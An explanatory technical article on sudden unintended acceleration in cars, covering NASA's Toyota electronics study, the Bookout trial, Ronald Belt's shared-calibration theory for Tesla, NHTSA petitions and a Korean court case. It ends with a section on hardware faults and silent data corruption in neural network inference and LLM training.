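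NASA's engineers produced such a failure with electrical noise. They first exposed six cars, all from owners who had complained, to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 for typical certification. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened. The engineers then fed a strong signal directly into both pedal wires. At 500 cycles per second, the engine ran up to 5,000 revolutions per minute, and the computer stored no trouble code. The effect stopped when the noise did. The test shows how one disturbance can corrupt two signals while leaving them in agreement, so that a comparison between them detects no fault. It is poor evidence about cars on the road, however, because the signal was much stronger than any source in a car and the engineers had to pull the two wires out of their bundle to inject it.

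### Two faults that look like a foot

NASA also worked out how damaged wiring could imitate a pressed pedal. The Camry's pedal sent the computer two signals, the second normally 0.8 volts above the first. With the pedal released, they were 0.8 and 1.6 volts, and the throttle opened fully once the first reached 3.0 volts. The computer stored a fault code if the difference between the two signals fell outside an allowed range.

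In the pedals that Toyota used from 2007, a stray connection between the two signal wires could go undetected if its resistance was below 200 ohms but above roughly 130 or 170 ohms, depending on the make of pedal. This is a latent fault, because the pedal still works. If the second signal wire then connects to the 5-volt supply through a suitable resistance, its voltage rises and pulls up the first wire's voltage through the hidden connection. Both voltages fall within the allowed range, and the throttle opens without triggering a fault code. Two faults could also do this in older pedals, but only if they arose within half a second of each other.

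NASA argued against this scenario by looking for near misses, faults in the same wiring that set a code. Only about 7 per cent of all combinations of the two voltages would open the throttle wide without a code, while 86 per cent would set one. If all combinations were equally likely, there would be about 12 faults with a code for each silent one. If silent faults had caused all 570 complaints that electronics might have explained, there should have been some 7,000 codes, but the warranty records contained 348 of the relevant kinds. By the same ratio, 348 codes would correspond to about 28 silent faults. Neither estimate is reliable, because real faults do not spread evenly over all voltages and warranty records miss later repairs. The argument still makes paired wiring faults an unlikely explanation for most of the complaints, though it cannot rule them out for a few.

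NASA found one half of such a pair in a faulty pedal, of the older type, from a complainant's car. A tin whisker, a hair of metal that grows from tin plating, connected the two signals with a resistance of 248 ohms. When the short occurred during driving, the computer stored a code and limited the throttle. After storing the code, it also switched to a wider allowed band. From the next start onwards, a slow press on the pedal made the car jumpy and could take it to full throttle, while a quick press still brought back the limited mode. If a mechanic cleared the code, it did not return. In every case the throttle closed when the driver released the pedal, so the whisker by itself did not cause the kind of event owners had reported. A second whisker of similar length was growing from a supply terminal in the same pedal but had not touched anything.

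In the other scenario, a software malfunction opens the throttle while the main processor keeps managing fuel and ignition, resetting its watchdog and exchanging normal messages with the second processor. NASA's software team searched the program using automated code analysis, mathematical models of its logic and measurements of its timing. They found no defect that would open the throttle by itself, but limited this finding to the tools they had used.

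NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further, announcing that there was no electronic cause, "Period", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. The U.S. Department of Transportation stayed closer to the findings in its own statement, saying that it had identified no such cause. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, complained that outside experts could hardly establish how the agencies had reached their conclusions. The complaint has some merit, because the published appendices leave blank several thresholds that the analysis depends on.

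According to the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, the regulator's investigators traced the cases they could explain to other causes: floor mats, sticking parts and drivers who pressed the wrong pedal. Many drivers reported that the brakes failed just as the car surged, but investigators since the 1980s had found no way for both systems to fail at once without leaving a trace. This is a good reason to suspect the wrong pedal in a typical parking-lot case, but a weaker one in a long run at speed, because pumping the brakes with the throttle wide open uses up the vacuum that assists them. A driver may then truthfully report that the brakes hardly worked. The National Academies also point out that the regulator looks for defects that appear in vehicles on the road and does not consider it its job to validate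 electronic designs.

### The Bookout trial

Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry in Oklahoma in September 2007 when it sped off a highway exit and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial in October 2013, Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that one task (a part of a program that the processor runs in turn with others) in the main processor calculated the throttle command and also carried out many of the safeguards, including storing most trouble codes. He said a single flipped bit in the operating system's list of tasks could stop this task. The throttle would then stay at its last commanded angle, and the safeguards that should have reacted would stop too because they ran in the same task.

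Barr testified that the watchdog would not detect that the task had stopped, because a timer routine kept resetting the watchdog whether or not the task was running. A check in the second processor could still act, but only when the brake signal changed, so a driver already braking might first have had to lift her foot off the brake. NASA had counted error correction among the car's protections, but Barr said the main processor's working memory had none. In tests for the plaintiffs, engineers deliberately stopped the task in running Camrys, and the throttle stayed open.

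Toyota replied that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, and that nobody had shown such a malfunction in her car or any other under real driving conditions. The plaintiffs pointed to long skid marks as a sign that she had been braking. On 24 October the jury found for the plaintiffs, awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family, and decided that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

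The civil jury had to decide what was more likely than not, and did not have to identify the bit, the task or the moment. Barr's evidence about the shared task is strong as a criticism of the design, because it rests on the code and on tests of real cars, but it is indirect evidence about the crash. The table compares this mechanism with the others.

| Mechanism | Produced in a test | Found in a car from the road | Tied to an accident |
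|---|---|---|---|
| A floor mat traps the pedal | Yes | Yes | Yes, including a crash near San Diego in 2009 that killed four people |
| A whisker connects the pedal signals | Yes | Yes, in one pedal | No |
| Two matching wiring faults | Yes | No | No |
| Strong noise on both pedal wires | Yes | No | No |
| The throttle task stops | Yes, by the plaintiffs' experts | No | Only by inference, in the Bookout trial |

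The blanks in the last row are weaker evidence than those above it. Wiring faults that almost imitate a pedal signal leave codes, so the shortage of codes is evidence against them. A bit flip that stops the task storing the codes would keep them from being recorded, so a shortage would be expected whether or not such a flip had occurred. The flip also disappears when the driver switches off the ignition, and NASA noted that the event data recorder of a 2005 Camry kept nothing from before a crash.

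## When the recorder stores the corrupted value

Newer event data recorders, unlike the one in the 2005 Camry, store the pedal position, speed and brake status from the last few seconds before a crash. Investigators of unintended acceleration rely heavily on these values. The strength of a stored pedal position as evidence depends on the recording point, the place in the signal path where the recorder reads the value.

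### Six places to take the value

An electric car with the two-sensor pedal from the earlier examples has six points between the pedal and the road where data can be recorded. The table compares them for three events that would all feel like sudden acceleration. In the first, the driver presses the pedal to 71 per cent. In the second, the driver's foot is off the pedal, but the software wrongly multiplies both sensor readings by six. In the third, the foot is off the pedal and the software requests no torque, but a faulty inverter drives the motor anyway.

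| Recording point | Driver presses the pedal | Readings multiplied by six | Faulty inverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage of sensor A | 3.00 V | 0.50 V | 0.50 V |
| Converter count, before any correction | 2457 | about 410 | about 410 |
| Pedal value accepted by the software | 71% | 71% | 0% |
| Torque command | high | high | zero |
| Measured motor current | high | high | high |
| Vehicle motion | surges | surges | surges |

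A recorder that stores the accepted pedal value produces the same record for a pressed pedal as for a corrupted reading that has passed the checks. Also recording the torque command, the motor current or the motion does not help, because all of them follow from the accepted value. Only the voltage or the uncorrected count differs between the two cases. However, the paired wiring faults that NASA studied raise the sensor voltages themselves, so a record of the voltages would also show a pressed pedal. Only an observation of the foot, for example by a camera, would contradict that record.

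Later recording points are useful for other questions. The owner of a 2015 Model S in California reported that his parked, empty car had moved down his driveway three times in half an hour. According to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), the car's log showed that it was switched off and that neither motor applied any torque. A record of the motion alone could not have ruled out the motors. Fresh snow covered the sloping driveway, and the car stopped on level ground each time, so the agency concluded that it had most likely slid.

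The same document describes where the recorded pedal values come from in Tesla's cars. Converters in the drive unit digitise the pedal voltages, and the unit sends the data over the car's internal network every 10 milliseconds. The car's log and the event data recorder both take their values from that network. For speed, the log of a Model 3 stores one value a second in steps of 0.05 mph, and the recorder stores five values a second in steps of 1 mph. If the two records agree, neither is likely to have garbled the message. But both are copies of one reading, so their agreement is no evidence that the pedal value was right when the drive unit sent it.

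### One calibration for two signals

Ronald Belt's theory concerns an error that would arise before that point. A pedal sensor's output depends on its supply voltage as well as on the pedal, so if the 5-volt supply drops by 2 per cent, both readings drop by 2 per cent even though the pedal has not moved. Engineers call such sensors ratiometric. This part of the theory is well supported. *A Cause of Sudden Unintended Acceleration Common to All Vehicles* (Belt, 2024) cites suppliers' catalogues and a study of Toyota's throttle system in which the consultancy Exponent confirmed the property by testing three types of pedal sensor.

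Software can remove the effect by measuring the supply too. In Belt's model, the circuit scales the supply down to 1.65 V, half of the converter's range, and the software calculates

V = N × 1.65 / N_cal,

where N is the converter's count for a pedal signal, N_cal its count for the supply, and V the corrected signal voltage, which the software then scales back up to the sensor's range. If both counts fall by 2 per cent, V stays the same. If N_cal alone falls, V rises although the pedal signal has not changed. Belt builds on this in five steps:

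1. The software corrects both pedal signals with one shared calibration reading.
2. A very short dip in the supply coincides with that reading and lowers it.
3. The software keeps the low reading after the supply has recovered and scales both pedal signals up by the same factor.
4. The raised signals pass every check, and the motor delivers the torque.
5. The event data recorder stores a pressed pedal.

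The arithmetic holds. Let g be the factor, or gain, by which the low reading raises the signals. With the pedal released, the software calculates A = 0.50g and B = 0.25g, so A still equals 2B and the ratio check passes. The pedal travel according to A is

(0.50g − 0.50)/3.50 = (g − 1)/7,

and sensor B gives the same result. A gain of 2 therefore reads as about 14 per cent. For 100 per cent the gain has to be 8, so the calibration reading must fall to one eighth, from 1.65 V to 0.206 V. The effect depends on the voltage that a released pedal produces, because that is what the wrong gain multiplies.

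Belt applied the theory to one car in *Tesla Model 3 Susceptibility to Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2023), which he sent to NHTSA as a petition. The Model 3's pedal sensors start at higher voltages, 0.68 V for sensor A and 0.34 V for sensor B, so it needs a smaller gain.

| Calibration reading | Gain | Released pedal, general example | Released pedal, Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.650 V | 1 | 0% | 0% |
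| 0.825 V | 2 | 14% | 20% |
| 0.412 V | 4 | 43% | 61% |
| 0.281 V | 5.88 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.206 V | 8 | 100% | 5.44 V, fails the range check |

A driver who is already pressing the pedal would get more than the table shows. In the general example, with a gain of g, a true pedal travel of x becomes gx + (g − 1)/7, so a gain of 2 turns 20 per cent into 54 per cent.

The last of the five steps is the easiest to accept because the agency itself describes both recorders as downstream of the converters. If the other four steps occurred in a car, the fault would be silent and the record would make the driver appear responsible.

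### The evidence for a shared calibration

Belt did not have Tesla's circuit diagrams or software, so he relied on Damien Maguire, an Irish engineer who probed the board of a salvaged Model 3 inverter to find out which signal reaches which pin of the main chip. One pin carries a steady 1.65 V and connects to all four of the chip's converters. Belt argues that calibration is the only reason to feed one signal to four converters. According to the chip maker's data sheet, the pin can be used for calibration, and the company recommends a calibration voltage at half scale in one of its application notes.

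This shows that Tesla could have used the pin as Belt supposes, but it is weak evidence that Tesla did. According to the data sheet, the pin can also serve as a general input. The chip's built-in calibration function corrects only offsets, so Tesla's programmers would have had to write the gain correction themselves, and Belt infers that they did. Maguire's map from November 2020 labeled the pin as a measurement of the 12-volt supply, but the March 2023 version moved that measurement to another pin and left this one undefined. Belt learned of the 1.65 V from a private message.

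Belt's own pin table suggests another use. The motor current sensors give 1.65 V when no current flows, and a higher or lower voltage depending on the current's direction. A steady 1.65 V could be the zero point for those sensors, and a program that subtracted it from the current readings would not affect the pedal signals. The table does not contain enough information to determine which of the two uses is correct.

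A further difficulty, which Belt mentions in a note, is that each pedal sensor has its own 5-volt supply, so a single calibration reading could fully correct only one of them. He calls this a flaw in Tesla's design and does not know the reason for it. The mismatch could equally mean that the 1.65 V signal has nothing to do with correcting the pedal.

Engineers who work on Tesla hardware have objected too. InsideEVs' *NHTSA Investigating Tesla Unintended Acceleration Once Again* reports that some of them think the inverter in the petition is unlike the one Tesla uses. Jason Hughes, known for his work on Tesla's battery packs, said on Twitter that he did not believe a drop in the 12-volt supply could cause such a calibration error. Belt had taken the Model 3's pedal voltages from Hughes's measurements. Hughes knows the hardware, but his short public statement is weaker evidence than a measurement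 would be.

The theory also requires the supply and the pedal to be sampled at different times, because a dip that lowers both readings at once cancels out. In his 2024 paper, Belt extends the theory to all vehicles with electronic throttles and says that nearly all carmakers use a method patented by the chip maker Infineon. But the circuit in that patent samples the sensor and the supply at the same moment so that changes in the supply cancel. Belt's error can arise only if programmers depart from this and measure the supply less often, perhaps once a minute. He suggests that they do so to save computing time, because the supply normally changes slowly as the electronics warm up. This is plausible, but he infers it and cites no maker's document. He also accepts that some makers may test the supply reading and reject an abnormal one, which would prevent the error.

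### From the steering motor to the calibration reading

According to Belt, the voltage dip begins with the power steering. When a driver turns the wheel sharply at low speed, the steering motor may draw over 100 A, and three to five times as much for a few hundred microseconds after it switches on. The battery and the converter that charges it cannot deliver that much current, so the voltage on the 12-volt line collapses.

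The evidence Belt cites shows smaller dips. Academic researchers recorded voltage spikes on a car's supply during a slalom. In a 2018 General Motors recall, the power steering could cut out because the supply fell below 8.8 V for more than a second. Neither dip would necessarily disturb the pedal circuit, because a voltage regulator produces the circuit's 5-volt supply from the 12-volt line, and 8.8 V is normally enough for that. Belt recognises that the regulator masks slow changes, yet his tables pair 6.3 V on the 12-volt line with a calibration reading at half its proper value, and 4.2 V with a reading at a third, as if there were no regulator.

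A deeper dip, to 2 V or less, is a more serious test. The regulator's input would then be too low, and the 5-volt supply would depend on the charge in its capacitors. Suppose these hold 10 microfarads and the circuit draws 20 milliamperes. In a dip of 100 microseconds, the voltage falls by

I × t / C = 0.020 × 0.0001 / 0.00001 = 0.2 V.

The calibration reading would then be 4 per cent low, and a released Model 3 pedal would read as about 1 per cent. A dip three times as long would raise the pedal reading to only about 3 per cent. For the pedal to read 100 per cent, the 5-volt supply would have to fall to 0.85 V. These component values are assumptions, and in some designs charge can flow back through a regulator whose input has collapsed, so the true figure can only come from measuring the real board. Belt infers that a spike passes through to the 5-volt supply because, according to the regulator's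 data sheet, its outputs keep operating when the input voltage is low. But a regulator that keeps operating might also hold its output steady.

The dip also has to coincide with a calibration. It lasts about 100 microseconds and the converter's sample about 10, so they overlap if the dip starts within a window of about 110 microseconds. If the software calibrates every 0.8 seconds, about one dip in 7,000 coincides with a calibration. If it calibrates once a minute, about one in 550,000 does. Belt says that the need for this coincidence explains why unintended acceleration is rare, at about 20 events per 10,000 vehicle-years. To reach that rate, each car would need about 15 sufficiently deep dips a year with the shorter interval and about 1,100 with the longer one. Nobody has published a count of such dips, so the theory can be adjusted to fit almost any rate, and its fit with the observed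 rate is not evidence for it.

### How deep a dip would have to be

In 97 per cent of the crashes whose data NHTSA analysed, the pedal value reached 85 per cent or more. On the Model 3, a gain between 5.15 and 5.88 would produce such a value with the pedal released. For that gain, the calibration reading would have to lie between 0.281 and 0.320 V, which corresponds to a supply between 0.85 and 0.97 V. A smaller dip in the supply gives a weaker surge, while a larger one pushes the signals out of range, so that the range check fails and the car stores an alert. Belt writes that the reading may come very close to zero, but at 0.1 V the gain would be 16.5 and sensor A would appear to give more than 11 V.

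If such dips occurred at random depths, most would miss this narrow band. Many cars should then have surged mildly or entered a limited mode with an alert. Crash data would not include all of these, since a mild surge seldom causes a crash, and the software may allow some margin above 100 per cent. Tesla's other models may also have different pedals. Even so, proponents of the theory still have to explain why nearly every recorded case falls within the band. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake and presses hard would naturally produce a value near the top of the scale.

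Tesla's cars also have a second processor, the pedal monitor, which checks both pedal signals and calculates the motor torque independently. Belt assumes that the monitor uses the same raised values and so detects no fault. The agency describes the monitor as a separate processor but does not say whether it has its own converters. If it digitises the pedal voltages itself and does not use the low calibration reading, it would register the pedal as released and could shut off the inverter.

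### The shape of the recorded curves

A wrong gain takes effect at once, so the pedal value should jump. In the two crash records Belt examines, the value instead rises slowly for about 0.8 seconds and then quickly to its maximum in less than half a second. He thinks it unlikely that two drivers in quite different situations would press the pedal in the same way, and attributes the curves to an electronic cause.

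His explanation needs two more assumptions. The first is that the software calibrates every 0.8 seconds and takes several low readings in a row, each producing a step up. The second is that a filter with a time constant of 300 milliseconds smooths the steps, so the output covers 63 per cent of a step in 0.3 seconds and 96 per cent in one second. With these assumptions he reproduces the curves well, but he chose the time constant to fit them and had no access to Tesla's code to confirm that the filter exists.

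The repeated low readings are hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. To explain one of the records, Belt needs the 12-volt supply to be at 11.3 V for three calibrations, then at about 8.5 V, and finally at 2.0 V. If each low reading requires a short dip to coincide with a sample, five in succession are practically impossible. If instead the supply sagged for several seconds, the regulator should have held the 5-volt line steady while the supply was at 11.3 V and 8.5 V. Belt also needs a calibration interval of 0.8 seconds to fit these curves, but in a later letter he suggests about a minute to explain reports of long runs in Paris and China. The software might calibrate at varying intervals, but that would be another assumption.

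### What the data from 118 crashes can decide

The 2021 decision answered a petition by Brian Sparks (DP20-001), which listed 232 complaints about Teslas, 203 of them involving crashes. NHTSA reviewed 217 crashes and had recorder data, log data or video for 118. It excluded six as unrelated to sudden acceleration. The other 211 all happened where a driver would be expected to brake, 86 per cent of them in parking lots, driveways and similar places. The agency found no vehicle fault behind any of them and attributed them to drivers pressing the wrong pedal.

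The agency's finding that the recorded pedal value was at least 85 per cent in 97 per cent of the crashes does not refute Belt, because his theory predicts the same record. The agency wrote that the data show the physical position of the pedal and can have no other source. That is true of a car without a fault, but the dispute is over whether the car had one. The crash locations don't show whether the driver or the car was at fault either. Drivers who are parking change pedals often, so they could press the wrong one, but they also turn the steering wheel a long way, which could make the steering motor trigger the fault Belt describes.

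The brake data are better evidence because they reach the recorders by another route. Belt lists the brake signals among the inverter's digital inputs, so a wrong converter gain could not change them. In 90 per cent of the crashes the driver did not brake at all, and in the rest the braking began less than a second before impact. This contradicts drivers who say they had their foot on the brake throughout. Belt's theory remains possible only for drivers who had their feet on neither pedal, which can happen in an electric car that slows by itself when the driver releases the accelerator.

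Braking would also have stopped the surge. If the accelerator reading rises first and the driver then brakes, Tesla's software cuts the motor torque to zero. If the driver is already braking when the reading rises, the software limits the torque so that pressing the brake pedal with a force of 85 to 170 newtons holds the car still. The software would treat a false pedal reading the same way as a real one. Belt's mechanism therefore cannot by itself explain a car that accelerated hard while the driver pressed the brake firmly.

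In a driveway crash in May 2019, the recorded accelerator value of a Model 3 rose from zero to 88 per cent in about a second and returned to zero 0.9 seconds before impact. The driver braked half a second later. A foot moving from the accelerator to the brake would produce this record. On Belt's theory, a new calibration must have ended the surge just before the driver reached the brake, which is possible but requires another coincidence. In a different car, one track of the pedal sensor was damaged, apparently by the force of the driver's foot on the accelerator during the crash. This physical evidence does not depend on the recorder, but it concerns only one case.

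About half of the crashes happened in the driver's first six months with the car. Inexperience with the pedals would explain this, while a voltage dip should not depend on how long someone has owned the car. However, the agency does not report what share of all driving was done by new owners, and in a fast-growing fleet that share is large.

Together, the data make pedal error the best explanation for most of these crashes, but they are not a direct test of the shared calibration. The agency examined two earlier theories by Belt, from 2018 and 2020, and rejected both because they relied on incorrect event data and mistaken assumptions about the design. The calibration theory came two years after that decision.

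### Two petitions from 2023

Belt asked NHTSA in May 2023 to reopen the Sparks case. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), the agency opened his request on 29 June as DP23-002, covering an estimated 1.8 million Teslas of model years 2013 to 2023. The only report listed under it then was Belt's own submission. The agency opens a petition to decide whether to grant or deny it, so the opening does not imply that the theory has merit.

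Another petition from the same year, DP23-001, has a similar number and concerns many of the same cars, but its theory is different. Costas Lakafossis argued that Tesla's controls, especially one-pedal driving, make drivers more likely to press the accelerator by mistake. He wanted a lock that would force drivers to lift their foot from time to time and to press the brake before stopping completely. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) closed the case with a denial on 18 March 2026. The agency found only a handful of collisions that might fit the theory, and in those the cars had responded properly to the drivers' inputs. It also noted that many electric carmakers use one-pedal driving. The formal notice, NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2026), followed on 30 March.

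The denial doesn't decide Belt's petition. Lakafossis accepted that drivers had pressed the accelerator and asked why, whereas Belt says they hadn't pressed it. EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026), a trade-site report, likewise describes Belt's case as distinct and says it deserves to be evaluated on its own data. No decision on DP23-002 is publicly known, so its status is uncertain. The agency took almost three years over DP23-001, so little can be inferred from its silence about what it thinks of the theory.

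Belt has not shown the mechanism in any vehicle. He reports no measurement of a Tesla in which the calibration reading fell, no run in which a low reading raised the pedal value, and no recorder that stored the pedal as pressed while it was released. He calls the model hypothetical in his first paper. In his letter to the agency, he says the cost of an inverter board has kept him from running the test he proposes.

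In a simple test of the theory, an engineer would lift the 1.65-volt pin from the board, attach a wire and feed in a variable voltage. If the pedal value rose to 100 per cent when the voltage fell to 0.281 V, the software must use the pin to scale the pedal signals, and the checks must fail to detect the error. If the pedal value did not change, the theory would be wrong for this inverter. A positive result would not show whether a real dip can get through the regulator. Testing that would require measuring the 5-volt supply while the steering motor starts. Belt also suggests that Tesla's software should replace bad calibration readings and count them in permanent memory. The count would show how often the conditions for his mechanism arise across the fleet. A count of zero across hundreds of thousands of cars would be strong evidence against the theory.

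### Testing healthy recorders

During its investigation of Toyota, NHTSA also used 28 test events to check whether the company's recorders stored correct pre-crash data. This kind of test can find errors that affect every record, such as wrong conversion factors, swapped signs and delays, but not an error that occurs only when something else in the car goes wrong.

If each of the test's 28 events lasted five seconds, the test covered 140 seconds of driving in all. At Belt's estimated rate of 20 spontaneous events per 10,000 vehicle-years, the chance of catching one in that time would be about one in 100 million. A perfect result would therefore be equally likely whether or not the theory is true. To test the theory, engineers would have to produce the fault deliberately and compare the recorder's value with the real position of the pedal.

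Records can also be wrong while the car works correctly. Toyota issued a bulletin about such a case in the Mirai, its hydrogen car. While examining Tesla Model 3 crashes, NHTSA noticed that the recorder reports showed deceleration while the car's speed was rising and acceleration while it was falling. Tesla confirmed that its reporting software had reversed the sign of the acceleration, and corrected the error in a later version. In the driveway crash of May 2019, the recorder missed late braking that appeared in the log, and Tesla said that it could not find out why without the original report.

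The reversed sign misled Belt in 2020. He took the acceleration values as correct and theorized that a faulty brake-light switch made the brake pedal act as an accelerator. The speed, motor speed and pedal position in the same report all contradicted the acceleration values. Comparing quantities from different sensors exposed the mistake, and anyone who suspects that a pedal value is false can use the same method.

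### Gangneung

A family in South Korea used this method in court. In December 2022, a woman was driving her 12-year-old grandson through Gangneung in a SsangYong Tivoli when the car sped away and crashed, killing the boy. The event data recorder showed the accelerator fully pressed and the brake released for the last five seconds before the crash. The family sued the manufacturer, now called KG Mobility, arguing that the car had accelerated by itself and that the record was unreliable.

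They pointed to the recorded speed, which rose only from 110 to 116 km/h in those five seconds. That is an average acceleration of about 0.33 metres per second squared, very little for a fully pressed pedal. In April 2024, the parties re-enacted the drive on the same road with a car of the same model, and that car gained noticeably more speed with the pedal fully pressed.

The difference is a reason to examine the record closely, but it does not fit every theory of a false pedal reading. If the engine had responded to a corrupted value of 100 per cent, as in Belt's mechanism, the car should have accelerated as hard as if a driver had floored the pedal. Weak acceleration would fit better with an error in the recorder itself, or with an engine that was not delivering the power the software requested. It could also have an ordinary cause, since the Tivoli had already hit another car before those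 final seconds, and damage, the gear or the slope may have slowed it. A re-enactment on the same road with a healthy car would not reproduce the condition of the crashed one.

South Korea's National Forensic Service has attributed nearly nine in ten of the several hundred suspected cases it examined in recent years to drivers who pressed the accelerator by mistake. It could not reach a conclusion in most of the others because the car was too badly damaged or had no usable record. These findings make pedal error the likely cause in a typical case. But the service relies heavily on event data recorders, so its figures cannot show how often a recorder stores a false pedal value.

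On 13 May 2025, the court in Gangneung dismissed the family's claim. It accepted the recorder's data and considered it more likely that the driver had mistaken the accelerator for the brake. The family said they would appeal.

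## Hardware faults inside neural networks

Programmers can write a short formula that turns pedal voltages into torque, but not one that finds the lane in a camera image, so driver-assistance systems use neural networks for such tasks. A neural network consists of layers that use stored numbers, called weights, learned during training. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4. The results, called activations, are the inputs of the next layer. A large network has millions or billions of weights, and its behaviour depends mostly on them. A fault that changes a weight can therefore change what the network does even though the processor executes every instruction in the right order.

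### One flipped bit in a weight

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent code E and 23 for a fraction f. Its value is

±(1 + f) × 2^(E − 127).

For 0.5, f is 0 and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006, a change of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
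| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰, practically zero |
| Top exponent bit, worth 128 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping an exponent bit worth k from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^k, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by 2^k. The top exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, and most weights lie in that range.

The effects of most bit flips disappear before they reach the network's output. If a weight of 0.5 is multiplied by an activation of 3, flipping the weight's lowest bit changes the product by less than 2 × 10⁻⁷, and rounding removes that change once the sum reaches about 10. Even a flip that doubles the weight changes only one of the hundreds or thousands of products in the same sum. If the sum is negative with or without the error, the activation function may set it to zero. When the network chooses between a few answers, a small error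 changes the choice only if the top two were nearly tied.

A weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸ is far larger than everything else in its sum. If it is multiplied by 3, the result is too large for the number format and becomes infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN ("not a number"). Standard floating-point arithmetic allows both values, so the program keeps running. A wrong weight affects every image until the program loads a fresh copy, whereas a wrong activation lasts for only one calculation.

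### What a defective graphics processor gets wrong

In many tests of neural networks, researchers flip one random bit and observe the result. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, examined whether real defects would produce such errors. They simulated, gate by gate, a production-class data-centre graphics processor (GPU) reduced to two of its processing blocks. In each run they held one signal permanently at 0 or 1, executed one of 63 small test programs and compared the memory with that of a fault-free run. The runs took more than three million hours of simulator time. About 25,000 ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a detected error or a hang.

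| What replaced the correct value | Share of wrong values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| Infinity or NaN | 1.01% |

Fewer than 40 per cent of the wrong but ordinary numbers had a single flipped bit, compared with 72 to 98 per cent in Alibaba's study of ordinary processors. Exponent bits flipped least often, which Tung and colleagues attribute to the exponent's simpler circuits. The silent runs contained about 600 million wrong values, an average of 24,000 per run. A fault in the control logic often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of a block's output. The wrong values tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, because the GPU processes data in groups of 32.

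A test that flips one random bit of a 32-bit number changes the exponent a quarter of the time and leaves all neighbouring values intact. It therefore produces far fewer simultaneous errors than real hardware faults do, as well as too many huge numbers and too few zeros. A network that passes such a test could still fail when a defect sets a whole block of activations to zero.

The percentages need careful interpretation. The output memory in these programs started at zero, so a calculation suppressed by the fault left a zero, whereas memory in a real program might still hold old results. The percentages also count values rather than faults, so the few faults that spoil a whole output count heavily. An alarm for NaN could therefore catch more than 1 per cent of the faults, since one NaN among thousands of wrong values is enough to trigger it. The simulation also used the old model of stuck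 signals, which Mitra and colleagues had called grossly inaccurate. Tung and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the wiring behind a defect affects the error more than the kind of defect does, but they did not simulate other kinds of defect to confirm this.

### Corruption during training

Training adjusts the weights in small steps. In the forward pass, the network processes some examples, and the program calculates the loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions were. In the backward pass, the program calculates gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a change in each weight. An optimiser then uses the gradients to update the weights. An error in one step can therefore enter the weights and affect all later steps.

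In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of 124 and 355 million weights from scratch 7,664 times, on 16 GPUs, with one acting as the defective one. They took the errors from a simulation of the same GPU's circuits, using only faults that its own protection had missed. The fault struck at rates from one step in 1,000 to every step. They judged the finished models by perplexity, which is calculated from the loss and is better when lower. They treated a change of up to 1 per cent as no change, because fault-free runs differ by that much. The table shows the results for the smaller model in three number formats.

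| Number format | Finished unchanged | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, 5 for the exponent) | about 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, 8 for the exponent) | about 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | about 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because FP8 runs that finish hardly differ from fault-free runs. But FP8 runs also crash most often, so the ranking holds only if a silently damaged model is worse than an interrupted run.

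The loss followed one of four patterns. In some runs it spiked and recovered, and in others frequent spikes made it rise permanently. In a third group, no NaN appeared, but the loss settled above its normal level. In the last group, the loss looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the clean run. Larger models from this last group still scored lower on two language tests. How much this matters depends on how much scores vary between clean runs.

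Faults in up to 1 per cent of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity. With a fault in every step, the median FP16 run finished with a perplexity of 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5 per cent of the runs reached 192 or more.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into matrix-multiply instructions on a real GPU. Their tool flipped chosen bits in the instructions' inputs and restored them immediately afterwards, so only the calculation was wrong. In their first experiment, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. They then targeted one sensitive exponent bit in the backward pass and varied how often the fault occurred. After 1,000 steps, the average loss was 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with a fault in one step in ten, 4.33 with one in a hundred,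 and 4.30 with one in a thousand, which was the same as without faults.

The two studies seem to disagree about where faults do most harm. Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass fairly robust and the backward pass sensitive. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in weight gradients did little harm, while errors in forward results did much more. Part of the difference comes from the number of GPUs. Tyagi and colleagues used 16, and averaging the weight gradients across them shrinks one GPU's error to a sixteenth. Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU. Averaging does not help against an infinite gradient. Training programs usually scale down gradients when their overall size exceeds a limit, and dividing by an infinite size turns all gradients into zero, so the work of every GPU in that step is lost.

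*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, an article in *IEEE Micro*, compared training on GPUs with real defects to training on healthy ones. It found that the damage correlated strongly with how stable the training was.

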